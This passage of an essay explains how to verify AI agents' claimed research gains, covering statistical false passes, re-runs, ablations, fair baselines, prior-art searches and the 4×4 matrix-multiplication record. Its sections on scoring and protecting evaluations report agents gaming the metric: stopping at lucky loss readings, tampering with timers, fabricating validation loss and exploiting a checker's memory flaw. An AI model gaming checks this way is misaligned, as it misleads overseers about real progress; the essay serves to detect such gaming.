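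| Threshold for p | Expected number of false passes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32.5 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.65 | 48% |
| 0.0001 | 0.065 | 6% |

A threshold that seems strict for a single entry therefore protects poorly against false passes in a long search. The last column assumes that each variant's luck is independent of the others'. Variants that share seeds and most of their code tend to be lucky or unlucky together, so the chance of at least one false pass would be somewhat lower, but the expected number of false passes would stay the same.

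A simple search loop can show false progress without any formal test. Imagine an agent that tries 198 worthless changes, the number of experiments in the autoresearch run by Belio's team. It scores each change once and keeps it if it beats the best score so far. Counting the baseline as the first score, the chance that the k-th score is the best yet is 1/k, so the expected number of "improvements" is

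1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/199 ≈ 4.9.

The log would show quick early gains and then a plateau, as real research often does. METR found that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished in re-runs.

Searching through many variants also exaggerates real gains. The best score among 650 equally good variants will typically be about 3.1 standard errors better than that variant's true performance. With the timing noise in *modded nanoGPT WR*, this error is about 0.4% of the training time if the agent times each variant once, and 0.14% if it averages eight runs. Some of the changes that METR lists for its two best agents had estimated gains of only about 0.1%, which an error of this size could produce.

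METR also found smaller total gains when it re-ran the final scripts. In the intermediate scores, the gains from Claude Opus 4.8's main changes add up to roughly 2%, but its final script was only about 1.5% faster in the re-run. For GPT-5.5, the gains add up to about 1.6% or 1.7%, and the re-run showed about 1%. Some of the shortfall may come from changes that save less time together than separately.

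### Fresh runs and shared seeds

The remedy is to end the search, freeze the candidate and run it again on seeds that played no part in choosing it, because luck on the old seeds won't carry over to new ones. If 32 worthless variants pass a first test at p = 0.05, an average of 0.03 of them will pass a fresh test at p = 0.001. The reviewer doesn't need to know how many variants the agent tried. The usual alternative is to divide the threshold by the number of attempts, which for 650 variants turns 0.05 into 0.000077. That works only if someone kept a full count, including the attempts that the agent abandoned halfway.

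METR told its agents to explore ideas with a few runs and to confirm promising ones with eight. After the search, its 40 or more re-runs covered every script that claimed progress and the best three intermediate scripts for each $500 spent. Including the runners-up makes sense because the script with the best raw score may just have been the luckiest. METR checked both that the re-runs were faster and that they met the target loss.

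Prime Intellect's fixed seeds stop an agent from choosing lucky seeds, but the agent could still unintentionally settle on a recipe that happens to suit those eight seeds. Rerunning the winning recipe on the same seeds would give nearly the same losses, so it would prove little. Anyone who wants to confirm Claude Fable 5's result of 2,726 steps should use other seeds.

During the search, though, reusing seeds is an advantage. If the agent runs the old and new recipes on the same n seeds and compares them pair by pair, the standard error of the average difference is

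σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n),

where ρ is the correlation between the two recipes' losses across seeds. With ρ = 0.75, the standard error is half what it would be with unrelated seeds, so eight pairs give as much information as 32 separate runs of each recipe.

Prime Intellect deliberately left this out of its agents' instructions, and the estimate of seed noise it gave them was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 sessions, the agent measured the noise itself. In 42, it also found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changes the loss, but much less than changing the seed does. Several models then redesigned their tests to compare recipes on the same seeds.

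Pairing helps only if the same seed affects both recipes similarly. Adding a layer, for example, can change which random numbers go to which parameters, and the correlation ρ between the paired losses may then fall close to zero. An agent can check this by calculating ρ.

Noise also hides real improvements. Prime Intellect saw weaker models give up on a whole family of ideas after one seed, or discard small gains because none of them passed the test alone. Stronger models tried borderline ideas on three seeds and ran eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. A reviewer should be equally careful with negative results, because an agent's note that a technique "didn't work" may rest on one unlucky run.

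### Gains that exploit the scoring

Re-running a script rules out luck, but a script that exploits the scoring will score just as well every time. A mild form of this is tuning the script to the exact point where the contest stops the clock. Claude Opus 4.8 let training run past the end of its schedule and stopped it at the first check where the validation loss reached the target. GPT-5.5's script stopped updating the model's feed-forward layers once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, so the last steps took less compute.

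Validation loss fluctuates from one check to the next, so stopping a run the first time it reaches the target tends to select a randomly low reading. Checking more often gives a script more chances to get such a reading, and GPT-5.5 varied this frequency, among other settings. The speedrun's maintainer rejected both changes as brittle but said that some of the underlying techniques, such as freezing parameters late in training, are reasonable. METR calls this a special case of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

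It is not always clear when fitting the stopping point becomes cheating. Claude Code's 2,930-step entry used a learning-rate schedule of 3,050 steps, so training stopped before the learning rate had finished falling. Prime Intellect discloses this, and choosing the schedule is part of the contest. Still, the best schedule for a run that stops early may not be the best for a run that finishes. Repeating the comparison with slightly higher and lower targets, say 3.29 and 3.27, can show how much a gain depends on the stopping point.

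Agents can also manipulate the score directly. In early versions of METR's task, agents tried to interfere with the timer, start from a model they had already trained, or make up the validation loss.

GPU kernels allow more ways to report a false gain, because a kernel has to be both correct and fast, and a flaw in either check can produce one. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and improve GPU kernels, and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Within days, outside users reported that they could not reproduce some of the gains. Sakana then published a correction acknowledging that the system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

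A memory flaw in the checker can let a kernel pass a correctness check without computing anything. The checker runs the original PyTorch program and leaves the right answer in a block of memory that it then marks as free. When the new kernel allocates memory for its own output, it receives the same block and returns it unchanged. The answer is correct and the kernel is extremely fast. Repeating the timing would not expose the flaw, because the timing is accurate.

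Hardware limits can help catch some of these cases. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its main memory, so a kernel that has to read 3.35 gigabytes from it needs at least a millisecond. If the reported time is shorter, the kernel has skipped some of the reading or the timer is wrong.

Invalid gains can also spread from entry to entry, as OpenAI saw in Parameter Golf, so a reviewer has to check the entries a record builds on as well as its latest change.

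### Protecting the evaluation

The main protection is to keep everything that produces the score out of the agent's reach. METR's agents could edit only one file, which held just two functions, one to build the model and optimiser and another to train the model. The system's administrator account owned the timing and validation programs.

The training code calls METR's runner to check whether the model has reached the target. The runner pauses the clock, validates the model and restarts the clock, so the agent never reports its own time. The agent could still try to train the model during set-up, before the clock starts, so the runner first checks that the model is untrained.

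To calculate the loss, METR's validator converts the model's logits (its raw scores for every possible next token) into probabilities that add up to 1. If the agent could supply the probabilities itself, it could give every token a high probability.

A model that can see the token it is supposed to predict, for instance because of a mistake in its attention mask, would get an excellent score if the score were calculated from its logits alone. An independent test can catch this if the tester changes the later part of a text and checks that the predictions for the earlier part stay the same.

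Prime Intellect cut its agents off from the internet, except for the connection to the language model. For each claimed record, a log file stored the exact source code and all eight losses so that outsiders could check them. A separate language model audited every session once an hour. After hundreds of reports with no sign of cheating or escape from the sandbox, Prime Intellect turned this monitor off and checked results itself when it looked at progress or exported the records.

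Language models are less dependable when they report what other agents did. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, Claude claimed that Codex had not tested any of its results on several seeds during one phase. Codex had, but Claude missed the files because their names followed a different pattern. A Claude-based monitor also listed Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex already had one at 2,949. A reviewer should therefore count runs and recompute averages from the log files instead of trusting an agent's summary.

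For kernels, the evaluator should generate the test inputs after the agent has submitted its code. If the agent knows the inputs, its kernel can store the answers or handle only those cases. The inputs also need enough variety, because if the correct output is almost the same for every test input, a kernel that always returns that value will pass. The evaluator should use new inputs for each timed call so that a kernel can't save its first answer and return it again. The timer must stop only after the GPU has finished, because a program can send work to the GPU and continue before the result is ready.

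If a correctness test doesn't need the reference program's output, a kernel can't pass by returning an answer that the program left in memory. For a kernel that multiplies matrices A and B and returns C, a tester can choose a random vector x of zeros and ones and compare Cx with A(Bx). This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. In exact arithmetic, a wrong C passes at most half the time, so testing with 20 random vectors leaves less than one chance in a million of missing the error. On a GPU, the tester has to accept small differences because of rounding, and a kernel can gain speed by using less precise arithmetic that stays just within the tolerance. A report of a speedup should therefore include the size of the numerical error.

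## Finding which part of the change causes the gain

A submission usually contains several changes, and any of them could be responsible for a gain that holds up in fresh runs. For example, an agent may present a new optimiser but also raise the learning rate, lengthen the schedule and replace a slow library call in the same file. If the higher learning rate produces all of the gain, the result is no evidence that the optimiser helps, however original it is. The reviewer therefore has to find which part of the submission causes the gain and judge whether that part is new.

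The contribution of an AI system called the Hive AI to the NanoGPT speedrun shows how small the part that causes a gain can be. Larry Dial, a contestant, describes it in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The model has skip connections, which carry information from early layers straight to later ones. These used to start with the same weight as the main path. The Hive AI replaced the weight with a gate, a learned function whose output lies between 0 and 1, and set the gate to start at 0.18. The change saved about a second. Dial attributes the gain to the low starting value, which he says makes the model worse early in training but better at the end, because it encourages the model to form deeper pathways. If he is right, an ordinary weight that starts at 0.18 might do just as well, and the gate, which looks like the new mechanism, might contribute nothing. Running one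 more version of the script, with that weight in place of the gate, would show whether the gate matters.

### Reverting changes one at a time

Researchers call this kind of test an ablation. For a whole submission, it goes like this:

1. Compare the new code with the record it builds on and list every difference, including changed numbers and software versions. Lines that only work together count as one change.
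2. Revert one change, keep all the others, and run the script on several seeds. Do this for each change.
3. After each reversal, retune the settings that depend on the reverted part.
4. Revert pairs of changes that might do the same job, or that might need each other.
5. Add the change that seems to carry the gain to the old record on its own.

The third step is easy to skip. A learning rate that suits a new optimiser may be far too high for the old one, so a reviewer who restores the old optimiser without adjusting the learning rate may overstate the new one's contribution. The same applies when a change removes something. A contestant called EmelyanenkoK ablated the model's feed-forward layers, found that the first mattered least, and removed it. Each training step then took less time, but the model learned less, so EmelyanenkoK added some steps to make up part of the difference. According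 to Dial, the net saving was about 1.5 seconds. Without the extra steps, the loss would have risen and the layer would have seemed worth keeping.

For a submission with 12 changes, reverting each one separately requires 12 extra versions of the script, and reverting every pair requires another 66. With eight runs of each version, that makes 624 runs, which is practical when a run takes a few minutes but not when it takes a week. A reviewer with less computing time can limit the pairs to changes that are obviously connected.

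Prime Intellect used about 5% of the runs in its May 2026 experiment for this kind of pruning. For Claude Code's 2,930-step entry, it also let the model readjust some settings during the pruning. This round of pruning lowered the step count by about 20, a third of the entry's lead over the best human result. Prime Intellect attributes the improvement to removing harmful components, although some of it may come from the readjusted settings.

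A search that keeps only improvements can still end up with harmful parts. The agent may have kept a part because of a lucky score, or the part may have helped at first and stopped helping when something else began to do the same job. An agent that never retests its earlier additions won't notice either problem.

### Dividing the credit

Changes that affect each other make it hard to say how much each one saves. Suppose that the old record takes 100 seconds. With change A alone, it takes 97 seconds, with change B alone 98, and with both 96. A and B save 3 and 2 seconds separately but only 4 together. The size of the overlap is

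T(A and B) − T(A) − T(B) + T(neither) = 96 − 97 − 98 + 100 = 1 second.

The credit for each change now depends on the order in which someone adds them:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 100 − 97 = 3 s | 97 − 96 = 1 s |
| B first, then A | 98 − 96 = 2 s | 100 − 98 = 2 s |
| Average | 2.5 s | 1.5 s |

The averages add up to the full 4 seconds. Economists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in the 1950s as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. The number of measurements needed grows quickly with the number of changes. Ten changes can come in 3,628,800 orders, and calculating the exact average requires measuring all 1,024 possible combinations. Averaging over a random sample of orders gives a good estimate with far fewer measurements.

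Most published ablations only revert each change from the finished script. In this example, that credits A with 2 seconds and B with 1, which leaves 1 of the 4 seconds saved unattributed. Testing each change alone on the old record overcounts instead, crediting the two changes with a total of 5 seconds. These errors reverse when changes depend on each other. If A and B each saved nothing alone but 4 seconds together, reverting either one would lose all 4 seconds, so each would be credited with the whole gain.

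The average can also be the wrong figure for a claim of novelty. Suppose A is a published technique and B is the agent's own idea. Anyone could have added A to the old record, so B should get credit only for the 1 second it saves on top of A. The average gives B 1.5 seconds because half of the orders put B first. An announcement that "B, together with standard improvements, saves 4 seconds" would be accurate, but readers would remember the 4 seconds, and B contributed only 1 of them.

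### Sixteen changes to the speedrun

Dial's account breaks down a real series of records in this way. In the three months it covers, the record fell by about 20%, to 2 minutes 20 seconds, a saving of 35 to 40 seconds. Dial lists ten machine-learning changes and six engineering changes, and roughly estimates how many seconds each one saved. The estimates add up to 19 seconds for the machine-learning changes and 9 for the engineering changes.

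Two of the machine-learning changes saved about 4 seconds each. One adjusts how far back the model's attention layers reach as training goes on. The other updates the model's input and output layers only every second step. A third, which saved about 3 seconds, starts each training sequence at the beginning of a document instead of somewhere in the middle. The largest engineering change, a switch to a faster attention kernel called FlashAttention 3, also saved about 3 seconds.

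The listed savings add up to 28 seconds, which is 7 to 12 seconds less than the total saving. Unlisted changes, rounding and interactions between changes could all contribute to the gap, but the estimates are too rough to tell which of them do. The estimates do show that no single idea explains the total saving, and that about two thirds of the listed saving came from the machine-learning changes. They aren't precise enough to show that a change credited with half a second had any effect.

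These figures could not have come from the official record times, because eleven of the sixteen changes were submitted with at least one of the others. Submission 125, for example, includes the Hive AI's gate, a batched optimiser step and more use of low-precision arithmetic. Dial attributes 1 second of the gain to the gate and half a second to each of the other two, so crediting the gate with the whole gain would make its effect look twice as large as it is.

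Submission 140 shows how an ablation can go wrong even when the reviewer reverts only one idea. It introduced Backout, which lets the model subtract part of its earlier layers' output just before making a prediction, and which Dial credits with saving 2 seconds. It also changed the number of small adjustable weights that the script stores in a list, which he credits with saving another 1.5 seconds. The length of that list affects training speed, perhaps because of how GPUs read memory, though Dial says the cause isn't fully understood. Backout needs one of these weights, so removing Backout could shorten the list and change the training time for a reason unrelated to the idea. A reviewer can avoid this by leaving an unused weight in the list.

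The category labels can also mislead. Dial classifies updating the input and output layers less often as a machine learning change, but this change saves time because the GPUs exchange data for those layers half as often. Measuring both the number of steps and the time per step, with and without the change, is a better guide to the cause than the label.

### Giving the old method the same tuning

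An ablation compares a new part with the one it replaced, and the comparison is fair only if the old part is tuned just as carefully. An agent might try 200 settings for its new optimiser but test the old one only with the values already in the file. Human researchers do this too. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined claims that new optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice.

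They compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of training text ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned the optimisers in three phases:

- For six combinations of model size and data, they took one setting at a time, tried a whole grid of values, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped.
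- They identified the settings whose best values shifted with scale, and retuned only those for six more combinations.
- They fitted formulas to the results and used them to predict the best settings for the models with 1.2 billion parameters.

To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size,

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β,

where D is the number of training tokens. From this curve, they calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the new optimiser's loss. The speedup is that number divided by the number of tokens that the new optimiser used.

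Most of the large speedups disappeared. Many optimiser papers had copied a recipe from GPT-3 with such a poor learning rate that changing it alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimiser that is twice as fast as AdamW with the old recipe is therefore no faster than AdamW with a good learning rate. After equal tuning, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The paper that introduced SOAP had claimed a speedup of 1.4 times, and it was one of the few in which AdamW had been tuned separately.

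Giving every optimiser the same settings would also have been unfair. The best weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion. Comparisons partway through training were unreliable too, because two optimisers could swap places in the ranking as the learning rate fell towards the end.

Researchers found Lion with an automated search over programs and claimed that it outperformed Adam, AdamW's predecessor, on a wide range of tasks. In Wen and colleagues' tests, it was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly better, but it fell further behind as models grew. The search had produced a new and usable optimiser that needs less memory than AdamW, but its speed was no reason to prefer it for language models.

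Muon and SOAP, two of the best optimisers, were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu, Chen and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen settings for the larger models explain such declines (*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, 2025). When they scaled the learning rate and weight decay with the width of the model by rules they had derived, Muon, SOAP and the related optimiser Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly vanished when these settings were scaled incorrectly.

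Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters with a full search, and the loss came within 0.003 of the best they found. But that search was for AdamW, so Muon's predicted settings may have been further from the best ones. Even small errors matter because loss falls very slowly with computing power, roughly as C^(−0.05). Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% difference in loss therefore corresponds to a difference of 0.02 / 0.05 = 40% in computing power. The two teams disagree about what happens as models grow, but neither found the twofold speedups that others had claimed.

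For a speedrun entry, a good control is to run the same agent for the same number of experiments with the old method and forbid the new idea. If the score improves just as much, the gain came from tuning. Conversely, a new optimiser put into the current record's script may look worse than it is, because dozens of contestants have adjusted the script's settings to suit its existing parts. Prime Intellect suspects that its agents abandoned some promising optimisers because they hadn't retuned the learning rate.

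### Trying a simpler search

A similar control is to compare the agent's search with a much simpler procedure. If the simpler procedure finds the same gain with the same amount of computation, we can't attribute the gain to the agent's more elaborate search. If that procedure only adjusts numbers, we also don't need a new method to explain the gain.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Karpathy's autoresearch task. Every method had 24 hours of GPU time and started from the same script. The classical algorithms could change only 14 settings, while the agent could rewrite the whole training script. The table gives the average of three searches in bits per byte, where lower is better.

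| Method | Best result |
|---|---|
| Starting script | about 0.991 |
| Random search over the 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Code-editing agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| Code-editing agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a standard tuning algorithm | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of the tuning algorithm CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The agent and TPE are effectively tied, because the gap of 0.0002 between them is about a tenth of the variation between searches, although Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent fell short. The tie means that an improvement of this size on this task could come entirely from better settings. To claim more, the agent's developers would have to show by ablation that a change to the code causes the gain.

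The choice of control matters. Random search achieved only about a quarter of TPE's improvement, partly because 56% of its trials ran out of memory. If random search had been the only control, the agent would have seemed to do something that tuning could not. The hybrid, in which the language model could override CMA-ES in 30% of trials, did best, so the model did contribute something. In one case, the model replaced a batch size of 61 with 64, which suits GPUs better.

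The methods being compared also have to start from the same point. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) reports that a language model seemed to tune models for tabular data unusually quickly, but only because it started from a good default configuration. A classical search given the same default caught up within a few trials and then did better.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) proposes two controls for systems that evolve whole programs. The simpler one asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The other asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, and asks for another batch. Neither favours high-scoring programs when choosing what to show the model. The paper compares both controls with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, on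 nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve's developers had used. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

The simpler control matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. On ten programming tasks from a separate benchmark, both controls beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, the batch method beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six, but separate sampling did so in only two. Feedback from earlier attempts therefore seems to matter there.

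How people set up the problem often mattered more than the search. On one of the nine problems, an inequality whose bound should be as low as possible, every method lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482.

Hints in the prompt may have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing states the best known result and suggests standard optimisation routines for finding the radii once the centres are placed. The system reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to be sure of the difference, but anyone who credits a system with a discovery should publish the prompt, because the key idea may be in it.

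Neither system's developers appear to have published a rebuttal. ShinkaEvolve's lead author, Robert Lange, helped with the runs of his own system, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, so a careless set-up probably doesn't explain the result. The obvious objection is that $20 is too little for a complex search to show a benefit. Gideoni and colleagues respond by citing a later paper by Tsoukalas and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AlphaEvolve. That team spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on proving open mathematical theorems and found that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve.

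AlphaEvolve's own results are better evidence for evolutionary search, though they don't show that the search caused the gain. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both controls reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, which could explain its lead.

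A simple search can also score higher than a language model's search on the measure used to compare them, yet produce less useful results. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. On a score that counted only how much information the codes could hold, a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates without a language model, reached 1,037 after 14,000 evaluations. The language model's search reached 704 after 213,000. A good code must also correct many errors, and on a measure that includes this, the language model's best verified code scored 8.0, or 12.0 if one counts a code that splits into smaller ones. In the two cases where the language model had failed, the genetic algorithm's codes scored at most 4.0. But the version that reached 1,037 received no feedback on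 error correction, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a genetic algorithm with that feedback would have found equally good codes.

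## Searching for earlier versions of the method

Once a reviewer knows which part of a change produces the gain, the next step is to check whether someone had already published that part. Patent lawyers call such earlier disclosures prior art. A disclosure counts if it was public before the claim, even if few people read it or its author called the method something else. Much of the difficulty in searching is that people who come up with a technique usually give it a new name, and a search for that name misses earlier versions published under other names.

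### Describing the method without its name

Muon is a good example, because its inventors traced its ancestry themselves. The name goes back only to October 2024. Without the name, the optimiser is a short list of operations on each weight matrix:

1. Average the proposed changes over recent steps into a matrix X.
2. Divide X by its norm, a measure of its overall size, so that none of its singular values exceeds 1.
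3. Replace X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, where a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Do this five times.
4. Change the weights in proportion to the result.

Step 3 pushes all the singular values of a matrix towards 1 using only multiplication and addition. Searching for that operation leads to work in numerical analysis. The contest's README, as copied in Trendshift's *AI prompts*, cites a 1933 paper by Günther Schulz and a 2008 textbook by Nicholas Higham for this kind of iteration. It also credits Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse with suggesting the iteration in 2024 for computations in the optimiser Shampoo. Muon's inventors list narrower findings as their own, including the polynomial's degree and coefficients and the use of 16-bit arithmetic.

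Muon's coefficients differ substantially from those of the classical method. Each round turns a singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. The classical version, 1.5s − 0.5s³, eventually brings every value to 1, but a very small value grows only 1.5-fold per round, or about 7.6-fold in five rounds. With Muon's coefficients it grows 3.44-fold per round, or about 485-fold in five, but the values never settle at 1. They end up between about 0.68 and 1.13, which the inventors found makes little difference to training. The search found no earlier example of this fast, deliberately inaccurate version of the old iteration, or of its use in an optimiser.

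A reviewer can treat an agent's method in the same way:

- Write down the operations, and the conditions under which they work.
- Search for each operation by what it does, in the vocabulary of every field that might have needed it. Blending each token with the one before it is a convolution to someone who works on images and a two-tap filter to a signal engineer.
- Search code as well as papers. That includes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository, even if the maintainers rejected them. An idea that failed in one setting is still public.
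- Note the earliest public date of everything that looks similar.
- Make a table with the elements of the method in the rows and the sources in the columns, and fill it in from the sources' own text or code.

Closely related repositories deserve a separate search, because ideas move between them without appearing in a paper. Karpathy wrote in a January 2026 note, reproduced in Willison (2026), that many of the latest improvements to nanochat, his project for training small chat models cheaply, came from the speedrun's repository. If an agent working on nanochat appears to discover a trick, the speedrun's pull requests are the first place to look for an earlier version.

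### Two questions from patent law

Patent examiners assess novelty and obviousness separately, but reviewers of AI claims often merge the two. Examiners first reject a claim, however clever the idea, if any single earlier source discloses all its elements arranged in the same way. Otherwise, they assess obviousness by asking whether a skilled person who knew all the earlier sources would have combined them and expected the result to work.

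Testing only for novelty is not enough, because a trivial variation of something known also has no exact precedent. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, cites a chemistry example in which 2.2 million crystal structures found by the AI system GNoME were reported as new. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri later argued that many were unstable or trivially different from known compounds.

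American courts accept several kinds of evidence about obviousness. A combination is less obvious if an earlier source advises against it, which lawyers call "teaching away", or if people who wanted the result had long tried and failed to achieve it.

The analogy with patents has limits. A patent application has written claims that define the elements of the invention, whereas the reviewer of a contest entry often has to work out what its author is claiming. An examiner grants or refuses each claim, but a research contribution can be slightly new. Patent law also excludes mathematical formulas as such, so a better way to multiply matrices could be an important discovery and still not qualify for a patent.

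The idea of obviousness also depends on the assumption that trying things takes effort. An agent that runs thousands of experiments may eventually try almost any combination of known parts, so asking whether a skilled person would have tried something is less informative than it used to be. It still helps to ask whether they would have expected the gain.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The company presented this as the first improvement on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm "in this setting", and the claim depends on that qualifier.

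The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications to multiply two 4×4 matrices, because the product has 16 entries and each is a sum of four products. Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. One can treat a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks and use his method twice, first to reduce the problem to seven block products and then to compute each of those with seven multiplications, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications in total.

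But Shmuel Winograd had published a method that needs only 48 in 1968, a year before Strassen's. It relies on the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The right-hand side has three products instead of two, but a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second, so a program can compute each of them once and reuse it. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries needs two of the mixed products, which makes 32. The four rows and four columns need two products each, which makes another 16. The total is 48, and for n × n matrices with even n it is n³/2 + n².

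Two years later, Abraham Waksman lowered the count further. His saving comes from a second identity:

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) + (a₁ − b₂)(a₂ − b₁) = 2(a₁a₂ + b₁b₂).

Winograd's method already computes the first product on the left, so one extra product is enough to find the sum of a row term and a column term, after dividing by 2. There are 16 such sums, one for each row and column, but the seven in the first row or first column determine the rest by addition and subtraction. That makes 16 + 7 = 23 products for each pair of positions. A row of four has two pairs, so the total is 46.

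Both identities hold for complex numbers. If AlphaEvolve's claim were only that nobody had multiplied 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications before, it would be false, because a method that does so had been known for 57 years and one that uses fewer multiplications was also already known.

Winograd's and Waksman's methods work only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter, a condition Strassen's method doesn't need. Multiplying out (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) gives the term b₂a₂, whereas the matrix product requires a₂b₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so the entries in Winograd's and Waksman's methods can't be blocks of a larger matrix.

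This matters because such an algorithm is mainly used recursively. To multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a program can divide each into a 4×4 grid of blocks, divide those blocks the same way, and reach single numbers after six levels. If each 4×4 product takes 49 multiplications, the total is 49⁶, or about 13.8 billion. With 48, the total is about 12.2 billion, which is 12% fewer, and the advantage grows with the size of the matrices. Winograd's method could be used only at the innermost level, where the entries are numbers, so it would reduce the total by only about 2%.

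AlphaEvolve's algorithm doesn't depend on the order of multiplication, so it works at every level of recursion. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had already found an algorithm of this kind with fewer than 49 multiplications in 2022. It needs 47, but it works only in characteristic 2, meaning arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, as it does for single bits. Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, give the same history, from 49 to 47 in characteristic 2 and then to 48 over the complex numbers.

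The remaining claim is therefore that AlphaEvolve found the first known algorithm that uses fewer than 49 multiplications to multiply 4×4 complex matrices and doesn't assume that the entries commute. This is a substantial result. Specialists had known since 1969 that a better algorithm would be valuable, and their long failure to find one is strong evidence that it wasn't obvious.

The same check applies to another AlphaEvolve result, which lowered the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix from 66 to 63. For these sizes, Winograd's method needs (3 × 7 + 3 + 7) × 2 = 62 multiplications and Waksman's needs 60. Again, 63 is an improvement only among algorithms that don't require the matrix entries to commute.

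Later papers improved on AlphaEvolve's result. In June 2025, Dumas and Pernet published an algorithm that also uses 48 multiplications but has only rational coefficients, so it needs no complex arithmetic and, by their account, works over any ring except those of characteristic 2. They also published a rational version of the 63-multiplication algorithm. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (March 2026) presents a more accurate algorithm that still uses 48 multiplications.

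| Algorithm | Year | Multiplications (4×4) | Works on blocks? | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | – | 64 | Yes | None |
| Winograd | 1968 | 48 | No | Entries must commute |
| Strassen, applied twice | 1969 | 49 | Yes | None |
| Waksman | 1970 | 46 | No | Entries must commute, and division by 2 must be possible |
| AlphaTensor | 2022 | 47 | Yes | Characteristic 2 only |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | 48 | Yes | Needs complex coefficients |
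| Rational version | 2025 | 48 | Yes | Not in characteristic 2 |

Dumas and Pernet obtained the rational version by transforming the complex algorithm, so comparing the two element by element can miss that they are equivalent. Suppose P, Q and R are fixed invertible matrices. Instead of multiplying A and B, one can multiply PAQ⁻¹ and QBR⁻¹, which gives PABR⁻¹, and then recover AB. Because P, Q and R are constants, this doesn't add to the number of multiplications counted, but it can change all the coefficients. The resulting algorithm can therefore look different from the original while being mathematically the same.

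An agent could produce thousands of "new" algorithms in this way. In 1978, Hans de Groote proved that every algorithm that multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications is a transformed version of Strassen's. For larger matrices, a reviewer can compare quantities that the transformation leaves unchanged. Each multiplication in an algorithm is between a weighted sum of entries of A and a weighted sum of entries of B, and the coefficients of each sum form a matrix. The transformation preserves the ranks of these matrices, so two algorithms with different collections of ranks can't be versions of each other under it, while two with the same collection may or may not be.

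AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications used to multiply 5×5 matrices in characteristic 2 from 98 to 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published an algorithm that uses 95, which they obtained by transforming AlphaTensor's until one multiplication became redundant. Mossel cites their work as showing that standard combinatorial search could find some of AlphaTensor's "new" algorithms, and lists it among cases where claims of novelty were questioned.

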